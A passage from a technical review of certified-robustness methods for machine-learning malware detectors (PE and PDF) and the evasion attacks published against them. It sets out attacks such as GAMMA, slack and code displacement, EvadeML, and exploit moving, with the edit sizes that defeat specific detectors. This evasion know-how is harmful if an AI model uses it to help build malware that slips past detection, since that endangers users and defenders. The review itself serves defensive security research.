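*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar vote with much larger pieces. It pads or cuts every file to two megabytes and divides it into a fixed number of equal windows, from 4 to 24. MalConv classifies each window with the rest of the file removed, which is why the method is called window ablation. Ties again count as malicious.

The formula for D, the number of pieces that a block can affect, is the same as in chunk voting, and so is the margin of 2D votes for overwriting. DRSM-8 has eight windows of about 262,000 bytes, and DRSM-24 has 24 of about 87,000. The test results by number of affected windows are:

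| Windows affected, D | DRSM-24: bytes overwritten | Certified accuracy | DRSM-8: bytes overwritten | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80,000 | 53.97% | 250,000 | 40.85% |
| 3 | 160,000 | 49.91% | 500,000 | 18.85% |
| 4 | 240,000 | 45.10% | 750,000 | 3.70% |
| 6 | 400,000 | 26.80% | – | – |
| 8 | 560,000 | 17.38% | – | – |
| 12 | 880,000 | 2.03% | – | – |

The budgets are large, but nearly half of the files have no certificate, even with DRSM-24. The formula gives D = 2 for any block that fits in one window, so certified accuracy for a single overwritten byte is also 53.97%. RS-Del certifies far more files at 128 bytes on Sleipnir2, although the two detectors were tested on different datasets.

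File size probably explains much of this. Saha and colleagues exclude windows that contain only padding from the vote, so a short program has few votes. Even if every vote is correct, a malicious file needs at least four windows to reach the smallest margin, so it must be longer than about 262,000 bytes in DRSM-24 and 786,000 in DRSM-8. Benign files need a fifth window because a tie is classified as malicious. DRSM-4 has only four windows, so it can never certify a benign file, and its certified accuracy is 12.2%.

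Smaller windows let more files be certified but make each vote less reliable. Accuracy before any attack falls from 98.18% with four windows to 90.24% with 24, compared with 98.61% for ordinary MalConv. Saha and colleagues write that their detectors certify 37% to 64% of files against a 200-kilobyte edit. Their detailed results do not support the 64% figure, since no detector certifies more than 54% of the test set at any budget.

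The test files come from PACE, which combines about 15,500 benign programs from download sites such as SourceForge with malware that VirusShare provided in August 2022. The researchers do not fix a false-alarm rate. In one of their checks, a MalConv model trained on two older datasets was 98.91% accurate on VTFeed but classified 12.22% of the benign PACE programs as malicious, so a low false-alarm rate on one collection may not carry over to another.

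Saha and colleagues include inserted bytes in their threat model, but their certificate does not cover insertion in general because their method has no padding step to keep later windows intact. When discussing an attack that enlarges the DOS header, they acknowledge that the insertion shifts later bytes. The proof covers a block that overwrites existing bytes, and the margin is also wide enough for a block appended at the end.

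### A radius over EMBER features

The radius that Giri and colleagues report for their decision-tree detector is an L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the EMBER features. They calculate it as

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q),

where σ is the noise level, q is a lower bound on the majority's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.3 and 50 unanimous votes, R is about 0.3.

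The formula comes from a theorem that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 for detectors that add independent Gaussian noise of level σ to every input value. Giri and colleagues instead set a random 20% of the feature groups to zero and add noise to only 10% of the remaining features, so any given feature reaches the classifier unchanged in about 72% of the copies. The formula does not hold for this kind of noise, and they offer no new theorem for it.

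A simple example, which is not in the paper, shows how the formula can fail for decision trees, which are built from thresholds. Suppose a tree classifies a file as malicious if one feature is at most 5, and the file's value is exactly 5. The tree votes "malicious" on the 72% of copies that keep the original value, the 20% in which the value is zero, and about half of the remaining 8%, which contain noise, for a total of 96%. With 48 of 50 votes, the formula gives a radius of about 0.2. Yet raising the feature to 5.01 reverses the vote on every unchanged copy and leaves only about 24% of the votes malicious, so an edit of 0.01, well inside the supposed radius, changes the verdict.

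Giri and colleagues use a Wilson score confidence interval, which estimates how far the share among 50 sampled votes may be from the true share for the same file. It does not cover the votes on a different file, so the argument still needs a theorem about the noise to link the two files. Removing groups of features cannot provide that link here, because a group that the attacker has changed survives in 80% of the copies, which is enough to reverse the majority.

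Even a valid radius of 0.3 might not cover one appended byte, because one EMBER feature is the file's size in bytes. If the features are unscaled, appending a byte changes that feature by 1. If they are scaled, the change depends on the scaling, which Giri and colleagues do not report. They plot radii for individual files but give no certified accuracy. Their results are therefore evidence about how stable the detector's votes are, but do not establish a certified budget for program edits.

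### Later work and the budgets in common units

Deletion smoothing has improved since RS-Del, but the improvement was measured on text, not executables. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues tested deletion rates that vary with input length on four tasks, including spam detection and film reviews. Compared with a fixed rate, this raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The gains were largest for long inputs. A 50% increase would raise the median radius for executables on Sleipnir2 from 137 bytes to about 206, but the text results do not show whether executables would gain as much. Ponte and colleagues' 2026 benchmark still groups certifiable malware detectors into the same two families, random smoothing and voting on fixed chunks.

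The table below compares the executable results. Half of the test files have a radius at least as large as the median. Byte figures for chunk voting are upper limits for a one-megabyte file. Shares for DRSM are based on its two-megabyte input, so the same block is a larger share of a shorter file. The RS-Del share for malicious files is an estimate that assumes a typical file size of 250,000 bytes, which the other Sleipnir2 results imply.

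| Detector and test set | Edits covered | Budget in bytes | Share of the file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-Del, Sleipnir2, p = 99.5% | Any | 137 | 0.06% | Median radius; 96.5% accuracy |
| RS-Del, Sleipnir2, p = 99.9% | Any | 688 | 0.23% | Median radius; 83.7% accuracy |
| RS-Del, Sleipnir2, 1% vote threshold | Any | 582 | about 0.2% | Median for malicious files; 7.1% of malware missed |
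| RS-Del by instruction, Sleipnir2, p = 99.5% | Any, counted in units | no fixed value (137 units) | 0.06% of units | Median radius; 96.8% accuracy |
| RS-Del, VTFeed, p = 97% | Any | 22 | 0.0045% | Median radius; 92.1% accuracy |
| RS-Del, VTFeed, p = 99% | Any | 68 | 0.012% | Median radius; 86.9% accuracy |
| Chunk voting, BODMAS | One block overwritten | up to 100,000 | 10% | 93.49% certified accuracy |
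| Chunk voting, BODMAS | One block overwritten | up to 450,000 | 45% | 40.26% certified accuracy |
| Chunk voting, BODMAS | One block inserted at a permitted point | up to 500,000 | 50% | 85.57% certified accuracy |
| Chunk voting, BODMAS | One block inserted at a permitted point | up to 900,000 | 90% | 43.06% certified accuracy |
| DRSM-24, PACE | One block overwritten or appended | 80,000 | 4% | 53.97% certified accuracy |
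| DRSM-24, PACE | One block overwritten or appended | 400,000 | 19% | 26.80% certified accuracy |
| DRSM-8, PACE | One block overwritten or appended | 250,000 | 12% | 40.85% certified accuracy |
| EMBER feature groups, Giri and colleagues | None proved | none | none | Radius up to about 0.3 in feature space, without a valid proof |

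## How much published attacks change, and how certified detectors fare

Researchers have tested certified detectors with attacks that change anywhere from 17 bytes of a program to two million. The smallest edits fit inside the radii that deletion smoothing certifies, but they rarely evade even an undefended detector. Attacks that often succeed make edits hundreds or thousands of times larger. Chunk voting can certify robustness to some of these, provided the attacker adds less content than the file already holds.

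### The size of five published attacks

Huang and colleagues ran five published attacks on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and measured the edit distance between each original and its altered version. They set no limit on the number of edits.

| Attack | What it changes | Median edit distance | Compared with 128 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields (HField) | Header entries that do not affect how the program runs, such as section names | 17 bytes | Inside |
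| DOS header (HDOS) | Header bytes that modern Windows ignores | 58 bytes | Inside |
| Displaced code (Disp) | Pieces of code move to a new section, and instructions that do nothing take their place | 17.2 KB | More than 130 times larger |
| Slack | Unused bytes at the ends of sections, or data after the last section | 34.7 KB | About 270 times larger |
| GAMMA | Whole sections copied from benign files, with matching header entries | 2.10 MB | More than 16,000 times larger |

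The two header attacks rarely succeeded against ordinary MalConv. The DOS-header attack never did, and the header-field attack succeeded on 0.6% of the Sleipnir2 files (about three files) and 1.0% of the VTFeed files (about one). A 128-byte certificate for MalConv therefore rules out two kinds of edit that almost always failed against the undefended network.

Some other detectors are more fragile. Ponte and colleagues tested an image-recognition network that reads a program as a 256 by 256 greyscale image. It failed against rewritten DOS headers and small blocks inserted after the headers.

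Gibert and colleagues also cut ordinary MalConv's detection rate from 94.2% to 42.0% by inserting only 1,024 bytes between the headers and the first section. That is eight times the 128-byte budget and more than 688 bytes, the largest median radius that Huang and colleagues measured.

### Attacks on deletion smoothing

Huang and colleagues attacked RS-Del with 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. They ran each attack five times per file, for up to 200 rounds, and counted it as a success if any of the five versions changed the verdict from malicious to benign. White-box attacks had access to the network's internal workings. To adapt these attacks to RS-Del, the researchers replaced its votes with averaged scores, because votes change in jumps and don't show which small changes would help the attack. Black-box attacks had access only to the detector's scores.

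The researchers also tried transferred attacks, in which the attacker optimises a file against ordinary MalConv and then submits it to the smoothed detector. The table shows the success rates for the three larger attacks.

| Attack | Test files | Ordinary MalConv | RS-Del, direct attack | RS-Del, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced code, white-box | Sleipnir2 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 0.4% |
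| Displaced code, white-box | VTFeed | 94.1% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Displaced code, black-box | Sleipnir2 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Displaced code, black-box | VTFeed | 10.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Slack, white-box | Sleipnir2 | 57.9% | 85.3% | 2.9% |
| Slack, white-box | VTFeed | 96.0% | 43.9% | 1.0% |
| GAMMA, black-box | Sleipnir2 | 99.2% | 54.1% | 99.6% |
| GAMMA, black-box | VTFeed | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |

Both header attacks failed on every file against RS-Del. Huang and colleagues write that these attacks tend to fall within their certificates. That is true at a deletion probability of 99.5%, where certificates can cover edits of up to 138 bytes, but the detector they attacked used 97%, where the limit is 22 bytes. A 58-byte edit to the DOS header was therefore too large for this detector to certify. By the radius formula, even a 17-byte edit is certified only if at least 90.4% of the copies are classified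 as malicious.

Smoothing made displaced-code attacks less successful on both datasets, although the white-box version still evaded detection on more than half of the files. Its effect on the two largest attacks varied by dataset. The slack attack became more successful on Sleipnir2 and less successful on VTFeed, while the direct GAMMA attack became less successful on Sleipnir2 and more successful on VTFeed.

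Huang and colleagues count the six combinations of attack and setting separately. On each dataset, attacks succeeded less often against RS-Del than against ordinary MalConv in four of the six. Two of those four, the header-field attack and black-box displaced code, left little room for improvement because neither succeeded more than 10.9% of the time against ordinary MalConv.

The researchers suggest that slack and GAMMA add so much content that it overwhelms the signs that a file is malicious. They compare this to the "good word" attack on spam filters, in which a sender adds words typical of legitimate mail until they outweigh the spam. Random deletion is a poor defence against this because it removes original and added bytes at the same rate. For a typical Sleipnir2 program of about 250,000 bytes, GAMMA's median edit makes up nearly 90% of the attacked file, and so nearly 90% of what remains,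 on average, after random deletion.

### Resistance beyond the certified radius

Displaced code changes several hundred times more bytes than the 22-byte ceiling allows, yet the white-box attack failed on 43% of the Sleipnir2 files. A detector can resist edits outside its radius because the radius is calculated as if every copy containing an altered byte were voted benign. After 58 substitutions at 97% deletion, about 83% of the copies contain at least one altered byte. But a copy of a 250,000-byte program still has about 7,500 bytes, of which fewer than two are altered on average. So few changes are unlikely to flip most of a trained network's votes.

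Huang and colleagues ran the attack tests partly because their certificates also cover edits that would break the program, so the certificates may understate robustness to real attacks.

This extra resistance has been measured only against the attacks someone has tried, so it is not a guarantee. For displaced code on Sleipnir2, the transferred attack succeeded on 0.4% of files and the black-box attack on none, but the white-box attack succeeded on 56.7%. All three tests used the same detector and kind of edit, and differed only in how they searched for effective edits. For slack, the success rate rose from 2.9% with transferred files to 85.3% with a direct attack. Testing only transferred files would have made RS-Del look nearly immune to both kinds of edit.

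Direct attacks can also understate a detector's weakness. GAMMA succeeded on 54.1% of the Sleipnir2 files when it searched against RS-Del, but files optimised against ordinary MalConv evaded RS-Del 99.6% of the time. The direct search evidently missed many versions that would have evaded RS-Del. To save computing, it used only 100 random copies per verdict, which may have made the scores too noisy to guide it well.

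### Attacks on chunk voting

Gibert and colleagues tested chunk voting on 500 malicious files from BODMAS. They generated the added content with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful of ten candidates, varies them and repeats this for up to 50 rounds. The algorithm used only the detectors' scores, so it could target every detector in the same way.

The table gives detection rates for 512-byte chunks with MalConv as the base classifier. One attack enlarges and fills code caves, which are unused gaps between sections. The combined attack uses all the other kinds of edit. The last column gives the share of files that chunk voting certifies against each attack, whatever content the attacker chooses.

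| Attack | Ordinary MalConv | Deletion smoothing, as tested | Chunk voting | Chunk voting, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bytes in slack space and after the last section | 85.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| 4,096 bytes between headers and first section | 35.6% | 77.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| GAMMA, ten benign sections | 26.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Enlarged code caves | 22.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
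| Combined attack | 33.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

Chunk voting detected 96.8% of the same files without an attack, so the combined attack evaded it on about 12% of the files it had caught. Its certified figure of 81.6% is far above the 33.0% that ordinary MalConv detected. This comparison is strong because 81.6% is a lower bound for chunk voting, while 33.0% is an upper bound for MalConv. The gaps in the insertion theorem make the certified figures slightly too high, but probably not by enough to change the result.

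The measured detection rates are weaker evidence than the certified ones because the search for attacks was limited. Ordinary MalConv detected more files under the combined attack than under code caves alone, although an attacker who can make every kind of edit should do at least as well as one who can make only some. Gibert and colleagues also acknowledge that their genetic search fills slack space less effectively than the original white-box method.

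Chunk voting's higher false-alarm rate also makes it harder to evade, so these results are not directly comparable with those Huang and colleagues report for RS-Del.

The benefit also varies with the base classifier. With AvastConv, another byte-reading network, chunk voting raised detection under the combined attack from 31.2% to 79.2%, with 73.0% certified. With MalConvGCT, it raised detection only from 81.0% to 83.0%, with 69.6% certified. Under GAMMA, increasing the chunk size from 512 to 2,048 bytes lowered MalConvGCT's certified share from 92.0% to 84.4%.

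Gibert and colleagues injected increasing amounts of benign content and confirmed that detection by their method falls sharply once the injected content is as large as the original file. They describe this as a key vulnerability. The drop occurs at the method's proven limit, whereas RS-Del sometimes resisted edits far beyond its proven limit.

Saha and colleagues found that DRSM, their detector with larger windows, also resisted some edits that its certificate does not cover. The certificate covers a single contiguous block, but their nine attacks included code changes scattered throughout the file. Even the least robust version of DRSM improved on MalConv by 26.5% to 87.9%, depending on the attack. As with RS-Del, these gains apply to the attacks the researchers ran and could disappear under a better search.

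### Why GAMMA fits one budget and not the other

GAMMA's edits appear to be within chunk voting's certified budget in one study and thousands of times too large for RS-Del's in the other. Both the certificates and the attacks differ between the studies. Huang and colleagues did not limit how much GAMMA could add, while Gibert and colleagues did.

The published description of that cap contains an error. Gibert and colleagues write that they wanted to limit the injected content to twice the size of the original program, and so limited each section to s/L, where s is the number of sections and L is the program's size. For ten sections and a program of 100,000 bytes, s/L is one ten-thousandth of a byte, so the fraction must be upside down. L/s would allow ten sections of 10,000 bytes each, which add up to the size of the original program. The attacked file would then be at most twice its original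 size, which is probably what they meant by "twice".

Most of the payloads must have been smaller than this cap. Certified accuracy for insertions is zero when the added content equals the file's size, yet chunk voting certified 93.4% of the files against GAMMA, so that figure must refer to the amounts the attack actually inserted. On the full test set, certified accuracy is similar for a single inserted block between 20% and 30% of the file's size. Ten separate sections use up more of the certificate than one block of the same total size, so the typical total may have been even lower.

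The difference between the studies is large in bytes. Every program in the BODMAS sample is at most one megabyte, so the corrected cap never allows more than one megabyte of added content. The median in the RS-Del study is 2.10 MB, more than eight times the size of a typical Sleipnir2 program. No chunk-voting certificate could cover that ratio, even if every original chunk were voted malicious.

### A deletion rate of 3% or 97%

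The deletion-smoothing column in the chunk-voting table has a separate problem. Gibert and colleagues state that they removed each byte with a probability of 3%, "as in their original papers". But Huang and colleagues removed between 90% and 99.9% of the bytes, and in their attack tests they removed 97% and kept 3%.

The mistake could be in the description alone, but the running times suggest that it affected the experiment. Smoothed AvastConv took 1.28 seconds to classify 20 copies on an ordinary processor, or about 0.064 seconds per copy, while unsmoothed AvastConv took 0.054 seconds for a whole file. Copies with 97% of their bytes missing should take much less time than a whole file, unless the software padded them back to full length. The deletion step cannot explain the extra time, because smoothed MalConv took only 0.014 seconds per copy with deletion included.

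At a deletion probability of 3%, the radius formula gives log(1/2) / log(0.03), or about 0.2, which rounds down to zero. A single substituted byte remains in 97% of the copies, so the detector cannot certify robustness to even a one-byte edit. In effect, Gibert and colleagues compared chunk voting with a vote over 20 nearly complete copies of the file.

If the experiment did use a 3% deletion rate, its results cannot establish that chunk voting resists attacks better than RS-Del as Huang and colleagues designed it. They also give no reason to think the original design would have done well, since GAMMA evaded RS-Del on nearly every file in the transferred tests. The deletion rate does not affect the chunk-voting results.

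### Tests published in 2026

Ponte and colleagues attacked 30 detectors using 5,000 programs that were not packed. The smallest edits rewrite the DOS header, larger ones insert up to 4,096 bytes after the headers, and the largest use GAMMA to add up to 50 sections and several megabytes. Each attack could query its target up to 500 times. The researchers combine the results into a score between 0 and 1, based on the area under a curve of detection rate against edit distance. They do not list a success rate for each attack.

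| Base network | Undefended | Deletion smoothing | Voting on fixed-size chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Smoothing lowered the scores of the two networks that were already more robust and raised those of the other two. AvastStyleConv may have gained partly because its undefended version was poorly trained, with an F1 score of only 0.78 before any attack. A decision-tree model on EMBER features, which has no certificate, scored 0.80, higher than every smoothed detector.

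BBDnn reads only the first 102,400 bytes of a file, so much of GAMMA's added content never reaches it. Ponte and colleagues suggest that BBDnn's smoothed versions do worse because each vote relies on a smaller part of the program, and that part may consist entirely of injected benign content.

The score gives very little weight to the edits that deletion smoothing certifies. The curve extends to several megabytes, so the first 128 bytes account for less than 0.01% of its width, and a detector's score would barely rise if it withstood every possible 128-byte edit. The benchmark therefore tests the smoothed detectors mainly on edits that their certificates do not cover.

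The low score for MalConv with chunk voting seems to contradict the earlier tests, in which chunk voting detected 96.2% of files under GAMMA while ordinary MalConv detected 26.2%. Payload size can explain much of the difference, because the payload in the earlier attack was smaller than the program. Chunk size may also contribute. Ponte and colleagues give 32,768 bytes as an example of a fixed chunk size, which is 64 times the size used in the earlier tests and leaves far fewer votes per file.

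The researchers tested the benchmark's smoothed detectors only with transferred attacks, because direct attacks would have needed too much computation. They also shortened the files to fit in their graphics cards' memory and did not calculate certified accuracy. Transferred attacks missed most of RS-Del's weakness to displaced code and slack edits, so the smoothed detectors could score even lower under direct attack.

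Giri and colleagues tested their smoothed EMBER detector with a metamorphic engine, a program that rewrites machine code while preserving what it does. They do not report how many bytes it changed, but they found that most of the rewritten files' features stayed more than 99% similar to the originals'. The rewritten malware evaded the undefended detector 0.20% of the time and the smoothed one 0.14%. The undefended detector had missed 0.23% of malware before any rewriting, so this attack barely tested either detector.

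The undefended and smoothed detectors differed clearly only when Giri and colleagues also corrupted the features directly. With noise in 40% of the feature groups, the undefended detector missed 15.9% of the rewritten malware and the smoothed detector missed 0.4%. However, the smoothed detector had trained on similar noise, and the corrupted feature lists may not correspond to any program an attacker could build.

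## PDF certificates and the PDF edits tested against them

A PDF detector can read a document's tree of objects instead of its bytes, so a certificate can limit changes to the tree rather than the number of bytes changed. Chen and colleagues certified detectors against changes that can involve a huge number of bytes, such as inserting any number of benign pages. They also attacked these detectors with edits the certificates don't cover. One detector missed every malicious file in two of the attacks, and the one with the widest certificates missed about half.

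### Five properties and their unit

Subtree distance counts the branches under the root that differ between two PDFs. It has to include removed branches as well as added ones, because otherwise deleting a branch would leave the distance at zero. Chen and colleagues describe pooling the branches of both files and discarding those that are identical. Read literally, this counts an altered branch twice, once in its old form and once in its new form, but their examples count it once.

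The features of their detectors fall into 42 branches. The researchers defined five properties, each of which requires a malicious PDF to keep its malicious verdict whatever the attacker does within the limits:

| Property | What the attacker may do | Subtree distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | Delete anything within any one branch | 1 |
| B | Insert anything within any one branch | 1 |
| C | Delete anything within any two branches | 2 |
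| D | Insert anything within all but one branch | 41 |
| E | Insert anything anywhere | 42 |

Changes at a distance of one range from small to very large. Insertions under /Metadata can alter at most four of the detector's features, while insertions under /Pages can alter up to 1,195, which allows more than 10^359 combinations.

Subtree distance does not limit the number of bytes inserted. In an example from *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), inserted pages enlarged a malicious PDF from 36,028 bytes to 503,739 and increased the number of objects from 11 to 230. PDFrate's score fell from 0.998 to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5 for a malicious verdict. All of the new pages belong under /Pages, so the subtree distance is one. The insertion is about 13 times the size of the original file, far more than deletion smoothing or chunk voting could certify.

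Edits that alter few features can also have a large subtree distance. Xu and colleagues found a sequence of 85 changes that made Hidost misclassify 198 malicious PDFs. Many of the changes were redundant, and the sequence altered only 23 features. But those features lie in eight branches, and the sequence both inserted and deleted objects, so none of the five properties covers it.

The same difference in units affects certificates based on randomized smoothing. *CertRob* (Gao and Yan, 2024) develops one for PDF malware. Giri and colleagues say it smooths over features, constrains how they may change, and ranks them by Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a verdict. A radius counted in features does not convert to a fixed subtree distance. With the features Chen and colleagues use, a radius of four would cover any insertion under /Metadata, but covering every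 insertion under /Pages would take 1,195.

### How the verification works

For each file and property, Chen and colleagues express the permitted changes as a range for every feature. If the attacker may insert content, a feature that is already 1 stays at 1, and an absent feature in a permitted branch can take any value from 0 to 1. If the attacker may delete content, present features can vary and absent ones stay at 0. They then use symbolic interval analysis to calculate limits on the neural network's output over these ranges. If the malicious score stays above the benign score across the ranges, no permitted change can alter the verdict.

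The calculation uses no random copies, so these certificates have no sampling error. But the limits can be wider than the real range of scores, so a file that fails verification may still be robust. To make verification succeed more often, the researchers trained the network on both its ordinary error and the worst-case error from the same analysis.

Property B needs 42 checks per file, one for each branch that might receive content. Property A needs checks only for branches already in the file. The paper lists 15,672 such checks for 3,416 malicious PDFs, or about 4.6 per file, which suggests that a typical malicious PDF has four or five branches and that property C can remove almost half of them.

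### What the detectors can prove

The data come from Contagio, a public malware archive. Chen and colleagues named each detector after the properties used to train it, so Robust A+B was trained on properties A and B. The table gives verified robust accuracy on the malicious test PDFs and false alarms on 2,698 benign ones. The retrained network was trained, without verification, on PDFs with whole branches added or removed. The monotonic classifier is built so that adding features can never lower its malice score.

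| Detector | False alarms | A: delete in one branch | B: insert in one | C: delete in two | D: insert in 41 | E: insert anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained network | 0.15% | 98.51% | 0% | 87.47% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotonic classifier, 100 trees | 1.78% | 7.67% | 99.04% | 0% | 99.04% | 99.04% |
| Robust A+B | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 85.28% | 0% | 0% |
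| Robust A+B+E | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 58.58% | 88.96% | 88.99% |

The paper's conclusion gives 99.68% as the result for insertion, but the detailed results show that it is for deletion in one branch.

The ordinary network has no verified robustness to insertion, and an attack that followed its gradients defeated it on every file. PDFrate has a similar weakness, and Xu and colleagues found a likely reason. Most of the malicious PDFs in its training data contained no fonts, because their creators had not bothered to add text. PDFrate had therefore learned to treat missing fonts as a sign of malware, but an attacker can add fonts without changing the exploit.

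Against Robust A+B, the gradient attack succeeded on 0.03% of files when it could insert content in only one branch. The detector's true robustness to property B is therefore between 91.86%, the verified figure, and 99.97%. The zeros for properties D and E reflect a real weakness in the network, since the same attack succeeded on every file when it could insert content in 41 branches. These attacks changed feature lists rather than actual PDFs.

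The verified figures can be several percentage points too low. A detector trained on property D alone was verified on 99.91% of files for insertion anywhere, but on only 92.21% for insertion in one branch. Inserting in one branch is a special case of inserting anywhere, so the true figure for one branch must be at least 99.91%. The gap comes from loose bounds in the analysis.

Attack results can overstate robustness. Against the retrained network, the gradient attack left 84.6% of files correctly classified when it could insert in one branch and 94.7% when it could insert anywhere. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because inserting anywhere includes inserting in that branch, so the search missed successful edits that were available to it.

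Widening the guarantees from Robust A+B to Robust A+B+E also raises false alarms from about 15 of the 2,698 benign files to about 51 and lowers verified accuracy for deletion in two branches by almost 27 points.

Property A lets the attacker delete any branch, including one that holds the exploit or the entry that triggers it. Even the ordinary network provably still classifies 90.25% of files as malicious after any such deletion. Some exploits may survive because another branch refers to the same object, but the result also suggests that the detectors recognise many of these files by signs unrelated to the exploit, such as the sparse structure of hand-made malware.

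### Why two guarantees do not combine

Chen and colleagues did not define a separate property for replacing content, reasoning that many replacements are a deletion followed by an insertion. However, proving robustness to each step separately does not prove robustness to both together. For an example not in the paper, suppose a detector returns "benign" only when feature 1 is absent and feature 2 is present, and a malicious file has feature 1 but not feature 2. Deleting feature 1 or inserting feature 2 alone leaves the verdict malicious, but doing both changes it to benign.

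The same applies to moving an exploit from one branch to another, which deletes content in one place and inserts it elsewhere. Chen and colleagues report that such moves did not work against Robust A+B, and say this is because properties A and B cover them. Training on the two properties may well have helped, but the certificates do not rule out a successful move.

Attacks often both add and remove features. Xu and colleagues generated 2,859 PDFs that evaded Hidost. Of these, 761 only added features, 21 only removed them, and 2,077 did both. This last group, nearly three-quarters of the evasive files, would fall outside all five properties even if a detector could verify each property perfectly.

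### Evolutionary attacks on PDF trees

EvadeML, an attack developed by Xu and colleagues, searches for evasive files using a method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts from a malicious PDF and makes 48 variants by deleting objects, inserting objects from benign PDFs or replacing existing objects with benign ones. The Cuckoo sandbox opens each variant in a virtual machine and checks that it still makes the same network requests. The attack discards variants that no longer work and uses the detector's scores to choose which of the rest to modify further, for up to 20 generations.

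EvadeML found evasive versions of all 500 test PDFs against both PDFrate and Hidost. The search took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 for Hidost on one desktop computer. Inserting a single page object was enough to evade PDFrate for 155 of the files, while the longest successful sequence of edits had 354 steps.

Hiding the detector's scores does not prevent this kind of attack. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) presents EvadeHC, which uses only the detector's decision to accept or reject a file. It also evaded detection with all 500 PDFs, and took up to 80 times less work than trying random changes.

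Chen and colleagues strengthened EvadeML by choosing insertions more likely to alter the features their detectors use and by keeping a more varied set of candidates. They ran it on 495 of the same 500 files. It eventually evaded Robust A+B on all of them, but needed much larger edits than for the ordinary network:

| | Ordinary network | Robust A+B |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest features changed in a successful evasion | 49 | 159 |
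| Features changed to evade on every file | 133 | 475 |
| Steps needed to evade on every file | 2 | 43 |

Inserting pages in one branch can change more than 159 features, so an edit that changes 159 features can still fall within the certificates. The attack succeeded by combining insertions and deletions or by spreading its changes over several branches. Based on the verified accuracy for property B, fewer than 300 malicious test PDFs lack a certificate, and all 495 attacked files came from the test set. The attack therefore evaded Robust A+B on at least about 200 files that had a valid certificate against any insertion in one branch.

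The certified training clearly made the attacker's search harder, but how much protection this gives depends on the price of computing time. Evading one detector on all 495 files took between three days and two weeks on a desktop computer, or at most about 41 minutes per file on average. That is not long for someone preparing a single malicious PDF, but the attacker must be able to query the detector freely and see its scores.

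The same attack had little success against Robust A+B+E and the monotonic classifier. It learned that deleting objects lowered both classifiers' scores, but it sometimes deleted the exploit as well.

### Hiding malicious content in a benign file

Reverse mimicry starts from a benign PDF and adds a malicious payload to it. Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto introduced the technique in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (2013), against detectors that analyse a document's structure. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, describes three versions, which embed a script, an executable program or a whole malicious PDF that opens automatically. In each, the attacker keeps the addition as small as possible so that the detector still classifies the document as benign.

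The survey reports a test with 500 files of each kind. Every detector did well on some of the three versions and badly on others. For example, Slayer NEO detected embedded PDFs well because it extracts embedded files and analyses them separately.

Chen and colleagues made their own version by moving suspicious objects from malicious PDFs into a benign one, which produced 250 files that still worked. Robust A+B detected none of them. Robust A+B+E detected 50.8%, and the monotonic classifier detected 48.8%, or about five fewer files.

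All five properties protect files that start out malicious, so they do not apply to an edit that starts with a benign file. Property E may still have helped indirectly, because a benign document with a malicious payload resembles a malicious document with a large amount of benign content added, which is the kind of file used in training for property E. The resemblance is imperfect because the benign document lacks other parts of the original malware. Robust A+B was not trained to withstand insertions across many branches, which would explain why it missed every file.

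Certifying benign PDFs in the usual way would help attackers. If a detector guaranteed that a benign file would still be classified as benign after any insertion in one branch, an attacker could insert an exploit there and be certain of evading detection. A useful guarantee for benign files would require the verdict to change when the inserted content is harmful, so the detector would need to recognise harmful content. Chen and colleagues leave properties for benign PDFs to future work.

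### Attacks aimed at the certified properties

Chen and colleagues then designed attacks based on what each detector had been trained to resist. Against Robust A+B, the attack scattered its insertions and deletions over different branches. This reduced the median number of steps from 11 to 8 but raised the median number of changed features from 228 to 289. An attacker who knows the certified limits can therefore evade the detector in fewer steps, even if the resulting edit is larger.

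To evade the monotonic classifier, the attack moved the exploit to another place where the PDF reader would still run it. A single move evaded the classifier on about 70% of the files. Adding content could never make a file look more benign to this classifier, but moving the exploit removed a feature that had marked the file as malicious.

The attack on Robust A+B+E combined moving and scattering. After three weeks, the detector still caught 44% of the files, and the search had stopped making progress. Chen and colleagues attribute the stall to the search converging too early on similar candidates, and expect that an improved search could evade the detector completely. The 44% is therefore an upper limit on the detector's resistance to this kind of edit.

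The detectors ranked differently against a gradient attack that could change any feature. The researchers converted 495 of the resulting feature lists back into PDFs, most of which either no longer evaded the detector or no longer did any harm. None of the working files evaded Robust A+B, but about 60 of the 495 evaded Robust A+B+E. The attack was not designed to keep the exploit working, so it is weak evidence about either detector. It does show that a detector with wider certificates can be easier to evade with edits that the certificates don't cover.

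### When the detector and the reader see different trees

The proofs apply to the tree that the detector's parser recovers from a file, which may differ from the tree a PDF reader uses. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, attackers have placed content after a file's end marker, where Adobe Reader ignored it but PDFrate's parser counted it. The survey adds that no detector's parser implements the whole PDF specification. Xu and colleagues had to loosen their parser's rules to read many malicious PDFs, and took some duplicate samples as a sign that malware authors already use such tricks.

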